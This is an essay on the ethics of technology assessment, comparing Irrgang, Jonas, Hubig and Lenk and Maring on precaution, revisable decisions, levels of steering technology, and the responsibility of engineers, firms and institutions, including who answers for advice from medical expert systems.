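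Jonas's rule gives precedence to the bad prognosis, but it doesn't decide whether to go ahead with the release, because both options have one. The worst forecast for the release is an irreversible ecological disaster, which seems to be grounds for forbidding it. The bad forecast for doing nothing is that children will die, which is also irreversible and far more certain. One therefore has to compare the harms, so Irrgang has the better of the argument so far.

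A defender of Jonas could reply that the two harms differ in kind. Malaria is terrible but familiar, and people can fight it with bed nets, drugs and vaccines while they learn more about gene drives. They could still release the mosquitoes in ten years, whereas a release cannot be undone. This is a good reason for waiting, and it gets stronger as the possible harm gets larger. If human survival were at stake, only another threat to survival could outweigh it. Irrgang's 1996 essay set no point at which a possible harm is too great to be weighed at all, although the limit he later drew around the bodily basis of human freedom would presumably rule out risking humanity's survival. His appeal to urgent problems also carries a practical danger, since people selling a technology tend to present the problem it solves as urgent.

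Jonas supplies the kind of justification that Irrgang asked for. The two disagree mainly about smaller, more ordinary risks. Jonas's rule is also stricter than the precautionary principle in public policy. Bertrand points out that under this principle, governments take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. Bertrand considers the principle too weak for that reason. He also concedes that Jonas's stricter ethics is hard to combine with democratic procedures.

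### Keeping the decision open

Provisional measures come close to what Irrgang later called zetetic ethics. "Zetetic" comes from the Greek for seeking, and the ancient sceptics applied the word to themselves because they kept inquiring where others claimed to have found the truth. Irrgang, who had written his doctoral thesis on scepticism, devoted a section of *Hermeneutische Ethik* to zetetic ethics. In the section's heading, he describes this ethics as open, flexible and revisable, and as called for by uncertainty and by conflicts of values and interpretations. This fits his earlier wish for goals that leave several routes open.

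For gene drives, such an ethics would suggest starting with an island trial of a version that dies out after a few generations, and deciding again after each trial. It would also give Irrgang his own reason to be wary of irreversible steps, since nobody could revise the decision to take them. His position on irreversible harm is therefore closer to Jonas's than the argument about omission suggests.

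Hubig (2007), in *Die Kunst des Möglichen II*, worked out a similar position in more detail. He started from René Descartes, who in 1637 adopted a provisional morality until he had rebuilt his knowledge on firm foundations. Descartes hoped to move into a solid ethical house one day. Hubig thinks people today have no grounds for that hope and should build a good tent, which is stable but easy to repair, adapt and move.

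Descartes's rules seem to contradict one another. One tells people to keep to proven customs, so that anyone who wants something new has to justify it. Another tells them to choose the more probable course when they are uncertain and stick to it, like a traveller lost in a forest who keeps walking in one direction. They should also not strive for what is beyond their powers, and should keep improving their judgement. Hubig argues that the rules are useful because they correct each other. People who follow only custom will treat a new problem like an old one. Those who only stick to their decisions can ignore a serious danger, and those who only accept the limits of their powers become fatalistic.

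The rule about custom puts the burden of proof on new technology, which Irrgang refused to do. But for Hubig it is only one rule among several, and he too recognises that leaving a technology undeveloped carries risks. He goes further than Irrgang's 1996 essay by arguing that people should exclude what he calls "killer options", which would destroy most of the other options or damage people's ability to judge for themselves. This limit is based on option values, which protect the range of things people can do, and legacy values, which protect their autonomy.

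Keeping options open also burdens later generations. Hubig suggests that the qualities of a good tent could guide the storage of nuclear waste, among other things. If later generations can reopen a repository, they can repair a leak or use a better method, but they also have to guard it for far longer than any state has lasted. Sealing it spares them that work but takes away the choice. Revisability alone isn't enough to decide which is better, and Hubig admits that his criteria are still a long way from guiding concrete decisions.

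### The hermeneutic turn

Interpretation has since become a recognised approach in technology assessment. Radinković (2025), in *Hermeneutik der Zukunft als Hermeneutik der technischen Zukunft*, discusses the "hermeneutic turn" proposed by Armin Grunwald, a leading German technology assessor. Grunwald criticises forecasters for assuming that a technology develops by a causal logic of its own. Scenario writers consider a few possible futures, but new information technologies have so many conceivable futures, from universal solutions to apocalypse, that a short list is of little help. Grunwald therefore studies how people talk about future technologies now, because this talk already has effects and someone is responsible for it.

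Irrgang had made much the same complaint about forecasting in 1996. This does not show that he influenced anyone, since the failures of forecasting were obvious to everybody. Grunwald interprets what people say about a technology, whereas Irrgang interpreted mainly how they use it. Grunwald's approach deals better with the problem of timing, because people make promises about a technology long before there is a prototype. Irrgang was also interested in guiding images, which can be interpreted early too, but his interpreter also has to know how the artefact is built, which is difficult if nobody has built it.

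De Jong, whose bibliography lists nothing by Irrgang, asks when it is useful to assess a technology's likely consequences (outcomes-oriented ethics) and when to examine the visions, promises and concepts through which people make sense of it (meaning-oriented ethics). De Jong links the two approaches to a nine-level scale, developed by NASA, that measures how close a technology is to use. At levels 1 to 3, when researchers are still establishing that the technology can work, ethicists should mainly study meanings. They can also study outcomes at levels 4 to 6, and this becomes their main task from level 7.

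Quantum technology is de Jong's test case. She places quantum computers and quantum communication at the lowest levels of her scale, and quantum sensors, which make very precise measurements, at the middle to high levels. Ethicists have discussed the outcomes of quantum computing at length and neglected the sensors, which is roughly the opposite of what she recommends. She allows an exception when the possible harm is severe and the expectation is realistic. A large quantum computer could break widely used encryption, for example, so it may make sense to prepare early. This exception resembles Jonas's rule but also requires the warning to be credible.

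In his 1996 programme, Irrgang listed analysis, prognosis and evaluation without saying how much weight each should have at different stages, so an interpreter who followed him could spend years on the hypothetical risks of a machine that never works. De Jong's scale fills this gap. But Irrgang's idea of paradigmatic consequences raises a problem for de Jong, who expects the study of meanings to matter less once a technology is in use. The soya farmers changed their idea of weed control after they had bought the seed. An ethicist who had by then turned mainly to measuring outcomes could have counted the resistant weeds in every field without asking why so many farmers had stopped considering other ways to control them.

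## Responsibility among engineers, firms and society

Those who interpret a technology usually have to rely on others to act on the result. In Germany, these were often outside bodies to which parliament had left much of the steering of technology. In the 1996 essay, Irrgang included among them the standards institute DIN, the engineers' association VDI and the TÜV, whose inspectors check boilers, lifts and cars.

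Irrgang wrote that some of the power to shape technology was passing from people to technical systems and infrastructures, and that people then presented the requirements of these systems as practical necessities. A town with a large waste incinerator, for example, needs enough rubbish to keep it running, so the council may come to see recycling as a threat. Irrgang also observed that innovations prevail when they appear to be profitable, whether or not society wants them.

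The transfer to technical bodies had advantages that Irrgang did not mention. In his 2007 book, Hubig explains that European engineers were slow to write codes of ethics because they already had inspections, binding technical rules and protection against dismissal, which served much of the purpose that codes served for American engineers. Engineers are also better than members of parliament at deciding how thick a boiler's wall should be, but they have no mandate to decide whether a town should build an incinerator.

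### Four levels

Irrgang distinguished four levels of instruments for shaping technology. He described each in a sentence or two and gave few examples, but diesel cars can illustrate all four.

1. Professional ethos consists of the standards that members of an occupation share. Guiding images, guidelines and paradigms matter most at this level. An engineer who regards a dirty engine as bad work will try to clean it up before anyone orders it.
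2. Ethical rules include norms and values, and also the models and empirical rules that an ethical argument relies on. To weigh a diesel's low fuel consumption against the health of people who live on a main road, one needs a norm about harming others and a model of how exhaust gases spread.
3. Economic rules include the instruments of applied environmental economics. A government can tax cars by their emissions, which makes the cleaner engine cheaper to own.
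4. Legal norms allow courts to decide individual cases. Irrgang wanted people to check whether the criteria behind these norms stand up to philosophical reflection. He considered the targets, and the way people model them, decisive.

The last point mattered for diesel cars. Regulators wanted clean air in the streets, but for years they measured exhaust gases on a laboratory test bench. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. In 2015 the company admitted that about eleven million cars contained the software.

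Irrgang did not say who should act at each level. On one interpretation, professional ethos is a task for engineers and their associations, and law is a task for parliaments and courts. The other two levels are harder to assign, because governments write many of the economic rules and firms respond to them, while anyone can take part in an ethical argument. On this reading, firms are mainly something for others to steer, and the public has no level of its own.

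### What an engineer has to answer for

Listing the instruments does not settle who is responsible for using them. Irrgang wrote about the concept of responsibility in 1994 and published *Verantwortungsethik in der technischen Zivilisation* ("The ethics of responsibility in technical civilisation") in 1995. He referred to the latter in 1996 for the problems of evaluating consequences. In the same yearbook as Irrgang's 1996 essay, Lenk and Maring's *Technikbewertung* ("Technology evaluation", 1996) gave a fuller classification, distinguishing responsibility for one's actions and their results, responsibility that comes with a task or role, universal moral responsibility, and legal responsibility.

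All four types of responsibility applied to the engineers who wrote the Volkswagen software. They were responsible for what the software did, and their role was to deliver an engine that passed the test at an acceptable cost. They also had a moral responsibility to everyone who would breathe the exhaust, and the law prohibited such software. Lenk and Maring point out that conflicts typically arise where these types overlap, as role and moral responsibility did here.

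Irrgang's professional ethos and law roughly match role and legal responsibility, but his economic level has no counterpart in this typology. A tax, for example, changes what people do without making anyone answerable. This helps with what Lenk and Maring call the cumulation problem, in which many individually harmless contributions, such as CFC emissions, add up to serious harm. A government can tax exhaust gases without finding the driver who caused a particular asthma attack. However, a firm may consider the matter closed once it has paid the tax.

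The VDI's guideline 3780 on evaluating technology names eight values: functionality, economy, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society. Lenk and Maring found the guideline useful as an introduction but objected that it does not deal directly with ethical questions or separate the types of responsibility. It also addresses everyone involved in decisions about technology, including politicians, so it cannot serve as a professional code. Above all, they wanted priority rules for when the values conflict, for instance that preventing harm comes before increasing benefits.

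Lenk and Maring's example of a bad evaluation is a calculation by Ford, which they connect with the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Ford valued the benefit of a safety improvement at $49.5 million, based on avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt-out cars at $700 each. Fitting an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million, so the improvement did not seem worthwhile. Lenk and Maring condemn the disregard for people's right to life, and add that the calculation was wrong even in business terms because Ford had assumed too few accidents.

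A list of values would not have helped Ford much, because the company had considered both safety and economy and needed to know which should take priority. Ford was not solely at fault, since it had taken the monetary value of a life from the American road-safety regulator, and the calculation also covered other manufacturers' vehicles. The criterion itself therefore needed the kind of philosophical scrutiny that Irrgang demanded at the legal level.

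In 2002 the VDI adopted a code of ethics under which engineers are to put sufficient safety before functionality and economy, human rights before utility, and the public good before private interests. FEANI, the federation of European engineering associations, adopted the code in 2007.

### Speaking up

A code of ethics is of little use to engineers who lose their jobs by following it. The first American codes, from 1912 onwards, covered only how engineers should treat clients and competitors. The codes soon included a commitment to the public good, but they prohibited public criticism of a project. In 1932 the American Society of Civil Engineers expelled two members who had exposed irregularities in the building of a dam, even though their disclosure led to the culprits being punished. Later, engineers who warned of safety defects in BART, the San Francisco area's new railway, were dismissed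 even though they were right. Hubig reports that such scandals persuaded engineers in the 1970s that codes also had to protect the people who followed them.

Under the VDI's code, engineers who cannot resolve a conflict with their employer should look for institutional support. As a last resort, they should consider alerting the public or refusing to continue the work. The VDI commits to advising and protecting them.

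Engineers can also contribute before a conflict arises, as experts in public debate, a subject with which Irrgang closed *Hermeneutische Ethik*. According to Hubig, they owe it to the public to warn of problems early, point out alternatives, criticise impractical laws, help to write technical standards and guard against foreseeable misuse. But he gives them no privileged position in disputes about values. For example, an engineer can tell neighbours how loud a wind turbine will be, but has no special authority on how much noise they should accept.

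### Why institutions have to answer

Hubig's older essay *Verantwortung für die Technik* ("Responsibility for technology") explains why good engineers are not enough. Like Irrgang, Hubig starts with the example of a hammer. People who use a hammer control what they do with it and can correct their mistakes. People who use a machine only start a process that its designers have fixed. A large system, such as a power grid or a transport network, determines which actions are possible at all. Its developers, manufacturers and users are so far apart that nobody oversees the whole.

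Some philosophers conclude that engineers bear no responsibility for such systems. They compare an engineer to someone hammering in a nail during an earthquake, who cannot tell whether they missed because of clumsiness or the shaking. Hubig rejected this conclusion, but he also rejected the demand that engineers be moral heroes. If one engineer refuses to do a job, another can usually take over. In the well-known scandals, the people who spoke up often changed nothing, even when they suffered greatly for it.

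He also thought it impractical to give everyone a precise share of the blame. Someone would have to assign the shares, someone else would have to authorise that person, and so on. Some harms also arise only from many actions combined, so the shares would not add up to the whole.

Hubig therefore argued that institutions and organisations must bear the responsibility that individuals cannot. Individuals choose means to their ends, but institutions influence which means and ends are available by offering rewards, threatening penalties and providing infrastructure. Institutions should answer for the consequences they make possible. For example, a railway company that sets a timetable drivers can keep only by speeding is responsible for the risk, even if it never told anyone to speed.

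Hubig divided possible consequences into three classes, and the first two resemble the classes that Irrgang used later. The first covers risks that people can calculate within a limited area, and the second covers risks that they can study only through simulations. For the second class, Irrgang asked for reasons from those who would give up a technology because of a hypothetical risk, while Hubig put the burden of proof on those who want to introduce it. Hubig would delay widespread use until recognised simulations ruled the risk out.

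Hubig's rule is clearer about who has to prove what, but a single recognised simulation could delay a useful technology for years. He knew that delay can be dangerous, so he opposed a government office for controlling technology, which he thought would be too slow. He instead proposed special courts modelled on those for cartel law. These courts could stop projects that threatened the conditions of human existence, but would not direct technical development. Engineers could also appeal to the courts when they faced a conflict too large to resolve themselves.

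Lenk and Maring use the case of Manville to argue that a company can be morally responsible, even though only people can feel guilt. Manville, an American company that produced asbestos in the 1930s, knew that the dust was making its workers ill and did not tell them. By the time the case came to court, the directors had long been replaced. The new directors were not personally to blame for what their predecessors did, but the company still owed something to the people it had harmed. The legal outcome followed the same reasoning, since Manville had to stay in business and use its profits to compensate the victims.

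Lenk and Maring nevertheless insist that companies act only through people. They think corporate responsibility would be empty without personal responsibility, so they want to connect the two in a hierarchy. To divide up the work, they adopt a rule from the philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl that the state steps in only when individual engineers and firms cannot solve a problem that matters for the common good. The rule suits the facts, since Ropohl estimates that more than three quarters of technical development takes place in business and industry. It also lets the firm that hopes to sell a product judge it first.

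### Where the levels leave gaps

The Manville case shows a gap in Irrgang's four levels. Professional ethos binds the people who hold a post at the time, and a court can act only if someone has broken a law. Lenk and Maring note that in the 1930s there was no legal way to act against the company. Irrgang's ethical level could still apply, but he did not say that a company can have moral duties of its own. His account allows for this, because the actors whose return he described range from individuals to social institutions.

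Another gap appears when the levels conflict. At Volkswagen, professional pride and the law were reasons to build a clean engine, while saving money was a reason to use the software. Irrgang did not rank the levels or say who should step in when the economic one prevails, although he had complained that it usually does. The VDI's priorities help individual engineers with such a conflict, but they are less help to the firm's directors, who may not be engineers.

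National borders create another gap. In his older essay, Hubig mentioned West German companies that had moved genetic engineering abroad and so escaped control at home. A German tax or court could do little about this. Irrgang recognised that technical development crosses borders, but his levels include no international body. Hubig wanted the public to condemn such companies morally, with consequences for their business. That can work against a firm with a well-known brand, but is less effective against a supplier the public has never heard of.

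### Decisions handed to expert systems

Irrgang's own example of a doubtful transfer of responsibility is the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying if-then rules. *Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Artificial intelligence"), an essay he wrote with Klawitter around 1990, describes the difficulty of building one. Programmers had expected specialists to tell them their rules, but the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum found that specialists know thousands of cases and follow hardly any rules. The programmers therefore had to suggest rules and ask the specialists whether they were correct. The finished program may contain rules that no specialist ever used, and omit things that a specialist would notice in a particular case.

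Irrgang and Klawitter feared that such programs would conceal who had made a decision and give it a false appearance of objectivity. They asked who would be liable for a mistake, and whether a court could convict a computer. In 1996 Irrgang added that decision-makers must be able to check the system's knowledge at every step, or they risk acting technocratically. He cited his earlier article, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Expertensysteme* (1992), on this point.

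Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends antibiotics. A doctor follows its advice, and a patient is harmed because the program's rules did not account for the patient's weak kidneys. By professional standards, the doctor should have examined the case herself. Under an ethical rule like Irrgang's, she should not rely on advice she cannot check. But the hospital bought the program to save time, and checking takes time. A court would have to choose among the doctor, the hospital, the programmer and the specialist who approved the rules. All four levels apply, but each party can blame another, so it is still unclear who should be held responsible.

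Some people wanted to solve this problem by making the system itself responsible. Lenk and Maring report that an expert on medical computer law called for "system responsibility" at a parliamentary hearing without explaining the term. They accept that insurers could cover computer errors, but point out that insurance does not bring back the dead and is unlikely to make anyone more careful.

Hubig's approach gives a better answer. The hospital decided how many minutes the doctor had for each patient, and therefore whether she could check the advice. The hospital is mainly responsible if she had no time, but she shares the responsibility if she had time and did not check.

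Irrgang's condition is probably too strict. Doctors routinely rely on laboratory machines whose workings they cannot follow, and this is reasonable as long as somebody tests the machines and takes responsibility for their faults. Today's AI models learn from data and contain no list of rules for a doctor to read, so the condition would exclude nearly all of them. A more workable condition would require doctors to be able to question and overrule the advice, and a named institution to be responsible for testing the program.

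This version would not be enough for the most dangerous case Irrgang and Klawitter considered. They feared that states would entrust nuclear deterrence to expert systems so complex that nobody fully understood them, and that people might use this to escape responsibility for the extinction of humanity. The law could not hold anyone to account afterwards, because no courts would be left. They held AI researchers responsible for the results of their work and thought that limits on military research at least deserved consideration. A researcher who refuses to take part is as easy to replace as Hubig's engineer, so governments would have to agree on such limits.
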